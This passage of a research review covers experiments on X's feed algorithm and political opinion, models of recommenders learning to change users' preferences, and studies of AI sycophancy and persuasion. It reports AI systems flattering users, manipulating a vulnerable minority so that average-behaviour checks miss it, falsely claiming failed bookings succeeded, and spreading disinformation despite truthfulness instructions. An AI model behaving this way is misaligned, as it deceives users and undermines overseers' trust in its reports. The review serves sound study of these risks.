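Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues avoided this dependence by running an experiment on X without the company's help (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). X lets users choose between "For you", which ranks posts and adds some from accounts they don't follow, and "Following", which shows only accounts they follow, newest first. In summer 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to one of these feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main results cover 4,965 people.

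Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants had used the ranked feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. The researchers could therefore separately test switching the algorithm on for people who had it off and switching it off for people who had it on. The table gives the effects in points out of 100, with 95 per cent intervals for switching it on. None of the effects of switching it off is statistically significant.

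| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Finds the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |

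The first row shows the change in an average score based on how people ranked issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. The other rows show changes in the percentage of people. Switching the algorithm on moved an index combining all the questions about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move a person from the middle of the comparison group to about its 55th percentile. This effect is somewhat larger than that of a deep canvassing conversation, though the two kinds of study measured different attitudes.

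People did not become more likely to call themselves Republicans, and affective polarisation did not change. The shift in opinions came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. As with advertising, the effect was easier to find on newer questions than on long-held party loyalties.

The intervals in the table are wide because only about 1,200 people started with the chronological feed. The sample for switching the algorithm off was three times as large, and its estimate for the combined index was 0.017, with an interval of about −0.03 to 0.06 calculated from the *p*-value. An equal shift back in a liberal direction would have been −0.12, which is outside that interval, so the difference between the two results is unlikely to be due to chance.

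### How the feed changed whom people followed

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in the chronological and ranked feeds. Posts in the ranked feed had on average almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. Conservative posts rose from 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed to 17.1 per cent of the ranked one, while liberal posts rose from 32.0 to 33.0 per cent. Liberal posts remained much more common, as one would expect in a sample with twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The ranking changed the sources of posts more than their political leaning. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7 to 11.3 per cent, and those from political activists rose from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent.

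People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow some of the conservative activists it showed them. This also changed their chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows. By the end, posts from conservative accounts were 60 per cent more common in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. If they had then switched the algorithm off, they would have kept seeing those accounts.

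Gauthier and colleagues use this to explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect. People who had used the ranked feed for years already followed the accounts it promoted, and they kept following them after the ranking stopped.

The explanation fits the data, but the experiment tested only part of it. No participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again, so the researchers inferred that the effect lasts by combining results from two different groups. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the groups could differ in unmeasured ways. People who want more control over what they read, for example, may choose the chronological feed and also react differently to losing it.

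The results don't show that anyone at X chose this effect. The experiment took place after Elon Musk bought the company, but about a year before he endorsed Trump. An earlier study had found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain in *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argues that the system promotes whatever gets reactions, which in this case happened to be more conservative content. If so, X influenced its users' opinions without controlling the direction, though an owner could choose the direction by changing the ranking.

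### Why a null result from switching off proves less than it seems

The results from X show why the Meta experiments are not enough to conclude, as many readers did, that feed algorithms have little effect on politics.

Suppose 40 per cent of a platform's users would hold some opinion if the platform had never ranked their feeds. Over several years, ranking leads people to follow accounts that raise the figure to 45 per cent. Researchers then give a random half of the users a chronological feed for three months. These users still follow the same accounts and remember what they have read, so 45 per cent of each group hold the opinion. The researchers correctly find that switching the algorithm off has no effect, even though the algorithm had earlier changed the opinion of at least one user in 20.

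Switching off a ranking algorithm may leave people's political views unchanged either because ranking never changed those views or because its effects persist. Only an experiment that switches the algorithm on can distinguish between these explanations. Nyhan and colleagues raised this problem about their own study, which reduced people's exposure to like-minded sources because increasing it seemed less ethical. They warned that increasing exposure might polarise people more than reducing it depolarises them.

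The accounts that people keep following cannot explain all of the Meta results, however. Nyhan and colleagues' experiment reduced posts from the friends, pages and groups that users had chosen, and people who deactivated Facebook saw none of those posts. If the followed accounts were sustaining people's opinions, those opinions should have started to drift back in both cases. Gauthier and colleagues point to some signs of this. Deactivating Facebook reduced an overall measure of polarisation in 2018, and may have reduced votes for Trump in 2020. But most of the measures in 2020 did not change. Either Facebook had not changed these attitudes much, or people keep attitudes long after they lose the source of them.

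### Reranking hostile posts

Another experiment on X found that people's feelings toward the other party can move in both directions. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rerank the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days, without the company's involvement. The extension identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, and moved them up for some people and down for others.

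People who saw fewer of them felt warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt colder. Seeing more also made people sadder and angrier straight away. The changes did not significantly affect how often people reposted or liked what they saw, which suggests a platform could show less of this material without losing much engagement.

Piccardi and colleagues probably found an effect where Nyhan and colleagues did not because the two experiments targeted different posts. Nyhan and colleagues moved down everything from like-minded sources, including holiday photographs, and uncivil posts fell only from 3.15 to 2.81 per cent of what people saw. Piccardi and colleagues chose posts for their hostility. Their experiment also ran on X, which has more political content than Facebook, where Nyhan and colleagues ran theirs.

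Ten days is too short to show whether the change in feelings lasts. The researchers also designed the reranking themselves, so the result shows that a platform could change its users' feelings, but doesn't measure the effect of X's own algorithm. That algorithm had no detectable effect on affective polarisation in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment.

Research on YouTube has focused on whether its recommendations lead people to increasingly one-sided videos. Gauthier and colleagues cite studies of YouTube and Google's search engine that found little evidence of such "filter bubbles". The YouTube study used automated accounts instead of human viewers. This method separates what the system recommends from what a person would have looked for anyway, but it can't show whether the recommendations change viewers' opinions.

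### From a few weeks to many years

These experiments lasted between ten days and three months, while many people have used ranked feeds for more than a decade. The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) argued that researchers and reporters discussing the first Meta results paid too much attention to whether each effect was statistically significant, and too little to what anyone should have expected beforehand.

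All the Meta experiments could have missed an effect large enough to explain the recent growth in affective polarisation in the United States. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that polarisation has grown by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. If Facebook had caused all of the recent growth and its effect built up evenly, three months of Facebook would add about 0.005 standard deviations. A simple comparison of two groups would need more than a million people to have a good chance of detecting this. Allcott and colleagues' own interval for the effect of leaving Facebook runs from zero to a reduction of 0.062 standard deviations, which equals about three years of growth.

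Polarisation was already rising a quarter of a century before Facebook existed, so this does not mean that Facebook caused the growth. Small effects also need not accumulate, and the effects of most political advertisements fade within weeks. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that their results differed between recent and long-time Facebook users, but this is weak evidence against a slow build-up because nearly everyone in the sample had already used Facebook for some time.

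The experiments also changed the feeds of individuals while everyone around them carried on as before. A person who leaves Facebook still talks to friends who use it, watches news programmes that report on what is popular there, and votes for politicians who write for its audience. These influences affect both the treatment and control groups, so comparing the groups does not measure them. Allcott and colleagues note that removing Facebook from the whole country could change how people get information and what news organisations cover.

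X may have more influence of this kind than its size suggests. About 21 per cent of American adults say they use it, but many journalists and politicians are among them. If X's ranking changes which subjects these journalists and politicians think the public cares about, it could affect people who have never opened the app. An experiment that randomises individual users cannot measure this, however long it runs.

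Researchers also cannot assume that the effect on a whole society is larger than the effect on one person. If every feed became chronological, publishers and activists would probably post more often to stay near the top, and might regain much of the attention they had lost. Rival campaigns would adapt too.

Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning new users, who have not yet chosen whom to follow, to different feeds and tracking them for years. To measure effects that spread between people, they could change the ranking for whole towns or regions and compare them with others. Both would need a platform's cooperation or a law requiring it. Access to platform data has mostly become harder since 2020. X and Reddit have restricted outside use of their data, and since 2022 Facebook has not updated the dataset that Bagchi and colleagues used.

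## Can an algorithm learn to change its users?

Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranking changed whom people followed and shifted some of their opinions. Their experiment could not show whether the system had learned to change people because doing so increased engagement. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that an algorithm trained to maximise clicks will learn to change users' preferences, because it does best when their clicks are easier to predict. He argues that people with extreme political views click more predictably, so feeds push users towards extremes, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the results.

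Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, argues that a machine built to satisfy people's preferences may gradually shape those preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. He compares this to propaganda, which shapes people's preferences to suit those in power.

A simple mathematical model is enough to determine whether a system could learn to change its users, but whether existing feeds have done so is a separate question.

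### A formal model of preference change

Researchers often describe recommendation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choices. At each step the system observes a state, takes an action (in a feed, showing a post) and receives a reward (a click), and the action affects the next state. The system can learn by reinforcement learning, trying different actions and gradually favouring those that lead to the highest total reward.

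The user's preferences, *u*, are a hidden part of the state. If *a* is the post shown and *r* is the reward, then at each step *t*:

*r*<sub>*t*</sub> = *r*(*u*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>)

*u*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *f*(*u*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>)

The system tries to maximise *r*<sub>1</sub> + γ*r*<sub>2</sub> + γ²*r*<sub>3</sub> + …

The first equation makes clicks depend on preferences, and the second makes preferences depend on what the system showed earlier. The discount factor, γ, sets how much later clicks count. A short-sighted system, with a γ of 0, maximises only the next click. With a γ close to 1, the system gains from any change in preferences that brings in more clicks later than it loses now. A click counts the same in the objective whether the system found something the user already liked or changed what the user likes.

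Suppose calm posts get 5 clicks a day from a user. Angry posts get only 3 a day for the first five days, but after that her tastes have shifted and they get 8 a day.

| Days | Total clicks, calm posts | Total clicks, angry posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 25 | 15 |
| 8 | 40 | 39 |
| 9 | 45 | 47 |
| 30 | 150 | 215 |

A system that maximises clicks over one day shows calm posts, and one that maximises them over 30 days shows angry ones. The angry posts overtake on the ninth day. With no fixed end date, they win if a click tomorrow counts for more than about 83 per cent of a click today (γ above about 0.83). The system can choose angry posts without any concept of anger or taste, because it only has to learn that users who saw them in the first week clicked more in the following weeks.

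### Short-sighted systems with far-sighted selection

A company could try to avoid this problem by training its system to optimise only for the next click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that this precaution can fail. They point out that a recommender can predict its users' clicks more accurately either by modelling them better or by making them easier to predict, which it can do by altering their interests or driving away the unpredictable ones.

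Krueger and colleagues tested for this with a game in which a program's score depends on both its current choice and its previous one. Cooperating lowers the program's score by half a point in the current round but raises it by a full point in the next. A program trained to maximise only its current-round score should therefore never cooperate, and ordinary programs of this kind almost never did.

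The researchers then added a second layer of training, which ran many programs in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many now learned to cooperate. Each was still trained only on the current round, but the selection favoured programs whose earlier choices had put them in a good position. A different learning method failed even without this second layer, cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. This happened because a program that keeps repeating its choices tends to be cooperating again when it collects the reward for having cooperated before.

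The A/B tests that platforms use to tune their feeds could have the same effect. In the example of calm and angry posts, suppose a company tests two short-sighted systems that happen to favour different posts. A one-day test would choose the system that favours calm posts, and a 30-day test would choose the one that favours angry posts. With the 30-day test, the company would select a system that changes its users' tastes, although neither system had learned to plan ahead.

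Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Seeing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, and users came back more or less often depending on how much they liked the top article. With the second layer of training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and its users' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the remaining users were typically all of one type. The researchers stress that they built the changes in users into the simulation, so it shows only that the training method can speed such changes up. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60 per cent of the time, which suggests that less accurate ones could not exploit the opportunity to change users.

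One possible remedy is to keep moving each program to a different copy of the environment, so that it never benefits from its own earlier influence. This largely worked in the simple game but not on the simulated news site.

### Scoring a feed by users' original tastes

Clicks alone cannot reveal the problem, because a system that has completely replaced someone's tastes may still get excellent engagement. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose also scoring people's choices by the preferences they started with. In the example, a user whose tastes had stayed the same would give 30 days of angry posts only 90 clicks, while calm posts would get 150.

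People's tastes also change for other reasons, so Carroll and colleagues add a third score, based on the preferences users would have developed with a random feed. If a random feed would have left the user's tastes unchanged, angry posts score 215 + 90 + 90, or 395 in total. Calm posts score 150 on all three measures, or 450 in total, so a system trained on the total would choose calm posts.

The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose preferences drifted towards whatever they expected the feed to satisfy. They also made users with certain preferences choose less randomly, so that a recommender could get more engagement by moving people towards those preferences. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated runs.

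| Recommender | Engagement | Scored by original preferences | Scored by preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted system got 31 per cent more engagement than the short-sighted one and pushed nearly all users towards the same preferences. What users ended up choosing had no value to them by their original preferences. The short-sighted system moved users in the same direction, but less.

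Training on all three scores removed most of the harm, but it also cut engagement by about 30 per cent compared with the unrestricted far-sighted system, to below the short-sighted system's level. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

A real platform cannot observe preferences, so it would have to infer them from past clicks. Carroll and colleagues trained a model to do this and found that it predicted changes in the simulated users almost as well as a model that was given the true rules. It overestimated the combined score of the unrestricted far-sighted system, at 8.9 instead of 6.3, but still ranked the systems in the right order. The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a far-sighted system would manipulate people, and that nobody has measured how often this happens in practice.

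### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives a formal test for whether a recommender system can learn to manipulate its users. The test uses a diagram with arrows from each cause to its effects. "User tampering" is learnable if a path runs from a recommendation, through the user's opinions, to a later reward, and the system can get more reward by changing those opinions.

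A system that could learn to tamper with its users' preferences does not necessarily do so. It exploits tampering only if it makes some recommendation that it would not have made after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. This definition excludes a feed that shows angry posts simply because people already click on them. It is hard to apply to a real platform because training a system in that other world requires a good model of how users' tastes change.

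Kasirzadeh and Evans then simulated a recommender that showed each user 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A "strong left" user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on any other article. Each article from the opposing side raised a partisan user's chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75 per cent.

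The system learned a strategy with three stages. It first showed a variety of articles to find out which side the user was on. It then showed mostly articles from the opposing side, which polarised users even though few clicked on them. In the second half, it showed articles from the user's own side. It used the same strategy on partisan users who were not in its training, but not on centrists, because their tastes could not be shifted.

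The strategy brought little benefit. A much simpler recommender earned similar rewards by choosing the first ten articles at random and then sticking with whichever source had done best. By a rough calculation, showing the strong left user only left-wing articles from the start would earn 12 clicks on average (30 × 0.4), while tampering for half the session would earn at most about 11 in the second half (15 × 0.75), plus a few in the first. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that the system kept learning the harmful strategy even though a safer one did about as well, but this also means that a company would lose little by removing it.

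The simulation depends on the assumption that people who see the other side's articles become more committed to their own side. Kasirzadeh and Evans base this on a 2018 field experiment on social media. Neither Coppock's survey experiments nor Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook experiment found such a reaction. If people do not react this way, this particular strategy would only waste recommendations.

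The incentive is also hard to remove. One proposal is to reward the system for the clicks it would have earned from a fixed model of the user's original tastes. But if a user became interested in politics through her friends, the system would keep hiding political articles from her because its model was out of date.

### Steering people's choices in the laboratory

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) tested whether an algorithm could learn to influence people. Reinforcement learning needs far more interactions than volunteers can provide, so the researchers first trained a neural network to imitate how people had played a game. They then trained a second system, the adversary, to steer this network towards a chosen result, and tested the adversary on new people.

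In the first game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay, aiming to make people prefer one of them, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it could not make one pay more often. Even so, 157 people chose the target square 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 50 per cent that equal rewards might suggest.

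The adversary steered people by timing its rewards. It first rewarded the target square until a person had settled on it. It then assigned rewards to the other square when the person was unlikely to choose it, so those rewards went unseen. When someone did choose the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often to bring them back.

The adversary also depended on a good model of human behaviour. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm scored only 58 per cent against the imitation of human players, while the one trained on that imitation scored 76 per cent. The latter scored lower against real people, at 70 per cent, perhaps because they differed from the players whose data trained the imitation.

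In the second game, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary chose when the rare symbols appeared, but had no access to people's responses. People made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 rounds, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The third game had ten rounds. In each, a person received 20 units of money and could invest some with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary chose how much to pay back. When trained to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first to build trust, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. Another version, trained to make the final earnings equal, reduced the gap between the players. The same method can therefore work for or against a person's interests.

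A 20-point shift in choices is much larger than the typical effect of an advertisement or nudge. But the adversary controlled every reward in a game where people had no other information, no prior preference and only a few cents at stake. A feed is only one of many influences on its users. Dezfouli and colleagues also measured choices only while the adversary was controlling the rewards, so their results show that a system can learn to steer behaviour, but not that it can change what people want afterwards.

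### Whether existing feeds do this

Many feeds may optimise over too short a period to learn such strategies. Twitter's 2023 ranking combined predictions of how a user would react to each post, not of what she would like a month later. Carroll and colleagues cite work on reinforcement learning by YouTube and Meta as part of a growing trend towards optimising long-term engagement, and Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook had begun to build reinforcement learning into its systems. But we can't tell from the use of reinforcement learning alone how far ahead a system optimises, or whether it has learned to raise engagement by changing users' tastes.

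Noise makes the discovery harder. Suppose a change in tastes raises monthly clicks by 0.1 per cent, and the standard deviation of clicks across users equals the average. By the formula used earlier for advertising trials, a test would need about 36 million users for an expected *t* of 3. Only the largest platforms could run it, and it would compare just two versions of the feed. A system that had to learn which of thousands of kinds of posts had long-term effects would need much more data, unless the effects were larger. The immediate gains from showing people more of what they already like are far easier to find.

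This also means that an angry feed is poor evidence for Russell's claim about existing platforms. If angry posts get more clicks today, a system that optimises only for immediate clicks will promote them, and people's tastes may change as a side effect. Users may be no better off than if the system had learned to change them, but shortening its time horizon would not help, whereas changing what counts as engagement might.

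People also adapt what they post to the ranking. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes how American politicians became less civil because uncivil posts got more attention, and argues that many problems blamed on either algorithms or users come from both. If a platform's users come to prefer insulting posts, the cause may therefore be the ranking, the politicians or the other users.

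There is little field evidence that algorithms learn to change users' preferences. In Kalra's experiment, users largely kept their taste for toxic posts after random posts replaced their personalised feeds. Gauthier and colleagues' results are closer to what the theory predicts, since people on X continued to follow accounts the ranking had introduced to them. Neither experiment compared systems with different time horizons.

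A platform could test this by randomly assigning new users to a short-sighted or a far-sighted system for a year, then giving both groups the same neutral feed and comparing their choices. A difference would show that the longer horizon had changed people's tastes, but not that the change was bad. Russell points out that people acquire most of their preferences through experience, and that it is unclear whether a machine should serve the preferences a person has now or the ones they will have later.

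### Flattery learned from user approval

Krueger and colleagues warned in 2020 that the same problem can arise whenever developers train a system on human feedback, because the system can improve its ratings by changing what people prefer. Developers now train conversational AI partly this way. People rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. An answer can earn a high rating by being useful, but also by telling the user that he is right, which AI researchers call sycophancy.

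A model can learn to flatter without planning ahead, because flattery earns approval in the same conversation. It does not need to change anyone's preferences, since most people already like to hear that they are right. The objection that real systems are too short-sighted therefore barely applies to flattery. But evidence that a model flatters its users is not evidence that it has changed what they want.

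In an early demonstration, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) trained small language models to win approval from users simulated by a language model. The models learned to deceive and manipulate. For example, a booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, a model learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others properly, so a check of its average behaviour could easily have missed the problem. Filtering out bad answers during training helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

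These users were simulated, like those in the news feed studies, but a similar problem soon appeared in a real product. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

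The usual tests did not stop the release. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Their approval was a poor safeguard because it was part of the problem. OpenAI had changed several things at once, and its account does not establish how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

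*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) later found similar effects in language models trained to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14 per cent. Vote share rose by 4.9 per cent and disinformation by 22.3 per cent. Deception increased even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The audiences were again language models, which may be easier to fool than people or may fall for different things.

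In all these cases, the model gained approval for a single answer or conversation. A company could instead reward a chatbot for how often people return over several months. Its training would then have a long horizon, like that of the 30-day feed, and changing what users want from a conversation could raise later rewards enough to make up for any early loss.

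## Persuasion by conversational AI

OpenAI did not intend GPT-4o to flatter people, but anyone can instruct a language model to argue for a position. Since 2024, researchers have tested how well models persuade people when instructed to do so, in conversations with tens of thousands of participants.

In an early experiment on correcting false beliefs, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 talk with people about conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the moon landings were faked. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) note in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* that these dialogues durably reduced belief in a wide range of theories. In 2026 Costello and colleagues reported that language models can talk people into conspiracy beliefs as well as out of them.

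### Conversations about candidates

Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) used the same approach to change people's preferences between candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly matched each person with a chatbot that supported either the person's own candidate or a rival. The researchers told the chatbots to be positive, respectful and factual, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*

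More than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a preference scale from 0 to 100. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) puts this at roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Talking to a chatbot also strengthened the preferences of people who already supported the candidate it favoured, but it had a larger effect on that candidate's opponents.

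The shift is in ratings, not votes. The comparison with advertisements is rough because, as Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, the advertisements came from earlier studies with different participants and settings.

Factual arguments were more persuasive than discussion of the candidates' personalities. Some of the models' factual claims were false, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Vargiu and Nai warn that models may have more information about one side than the other and so spread "uneven inaccuracies". David Rand, a senior author of the study, said in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that an argument can mislead by omission even if its claims are accurate.

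### What makes a model more persuasive

Rand also worked on a much larger set of experiments in Britain, published at the same time. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports 76,977 responses from people who talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model that tried to change their view, and rated the statement again. Conversations averaged seven rounds and nine minutes. Across all the versions tested, people who had these conversations moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than a control group moved.

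Conversation with an AI model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation, but their experiments could not reliably detect a relative gain of that size, so the findings do not necessarily conflict.

The next table shows how much various changes to the models added to their persuasive effect, in points.

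| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model, commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

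The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so most of the difference in persuasiveness must come from how OpenAI trained the model after its initial training on text. That difference was larger than the estimated gain from using 100 times as much computing power.

The researchers trained the reward model, a second AI system, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the first model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could copy the method. The simulated news feeds described earlier learned to influence simulated users, but the researchers deliberately trained this system to change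 opinions, using data from real people.

The researchers also gave the models one of eight instructions on how to argue, and the instruction to use facts worked best. Telling a model to imitate deep canvassing worked worse than telling it to be persuasive. In Kalla and Broockman's doorstep experiments, however, exchanging stories changed attitudes and arguments alone did not. Those experiments concerned prejudice against groups of people rather than policy, and a chatbot has no experiences of its own to share.

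### More claims and less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used another AI system to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and confirmed that its ratings largely agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. The system rated 81 per cent of the claims as more accurate than inaccurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, and its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower.

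The instruction to use facts also reduced accuracy. With it, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62 per cent were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, of which 78 per cent were accurate. The number of true claims in a typical conversation therefore rose from at most eight to about 15, while the number of false ones rose proportionally more, from at most two to nine or ten.

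False claims do not seem to have caused the greater persuasiveness. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but became no more persuasive. Another training method made open models about 5 percentage points more accurate without reducing their effect on opinions. The methods tested so far have therefore tended to trade accuracy for persuasiveness, but developers may be able to avoid this.

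The researchers also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

### AI compared with campaign advertisements

Chen and colleagues compared AI with a campaign advertisement in the same experiment. In August 2025 they asked Americans whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. Before answering, some people watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds in favour of the policy, others talked with one of four AI models that argued for it, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The campaign video raised the share of people supporting the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the AI models raised it by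 20.3 points.

The researchers had planned the same comparison for the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the campaign video with a blank page. They instead used an estimate from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two samples. The adjusted estimate for the video was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for AI. Without the adjustment it was 9.7, so the size of AI's lead on this issue is less certain. The earlier study found no significant difference between older models and campaign advertisements.

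On college fees, AI had about 1.5 times the effect of the video. This advantage is much smaller than the gap between AI's effects on policy opinions and the small effects of presidential advertisements, because a video can also have a large effect on an issue like college fees. The AI conversations also took more effort than watching the video. In a typical conversation, the person read about 600 words from the chatbot and wrote 68.

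### AI against debaters and canvassers

Several of the researchers behind the *Science* experiments then compared AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run in Britain between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. A control group talked with an AI about a non-political topic.

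The researchers sought out strong human competitors. They held a tournament for 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth to the main experiment. They recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and half of them had held around 10,000 or more canvassing conversations in their careers. The best persuaders in each group could win £1,000.

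| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The 95 per cent interval around each lead extends about 1.5 points either way. AI did better on all ten issues, and no individual debater or online worker had an estimated effect larger than AI's average.

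In the last experiment, each participant received £1 and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Talking with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. But the canvassers were working in text and might do better face to face.

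### Whether facts explain the advantage

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then tried to help the debaters catch up with the AI by having 43 of them practise for eight hours with a new tool. It let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, and showed them how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's opinion and what the AI would have written at any point. When the debaters tried again, they made about 54 per cent more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance (interval −0.5 to 2.5). AI still led by 4.1 points.

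Debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the AI write messages about as short as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). So its advantage does not seem to come from better arguments, word for word. The rules also hindered the debaters, who could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. A campaign that let its staff do both might close some of the gap.

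The limits also reduced the number of factual claims the AI made in each conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, while the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think that their partner had lied.

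Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why making more claims might persuade people more. Each claim may add a little to the effect, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular person, or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. It also did not vary the number of claims alone, because the slower AI wrote shorter messages too. The number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of words did, but this correlation does not show that the claims caused the effect.

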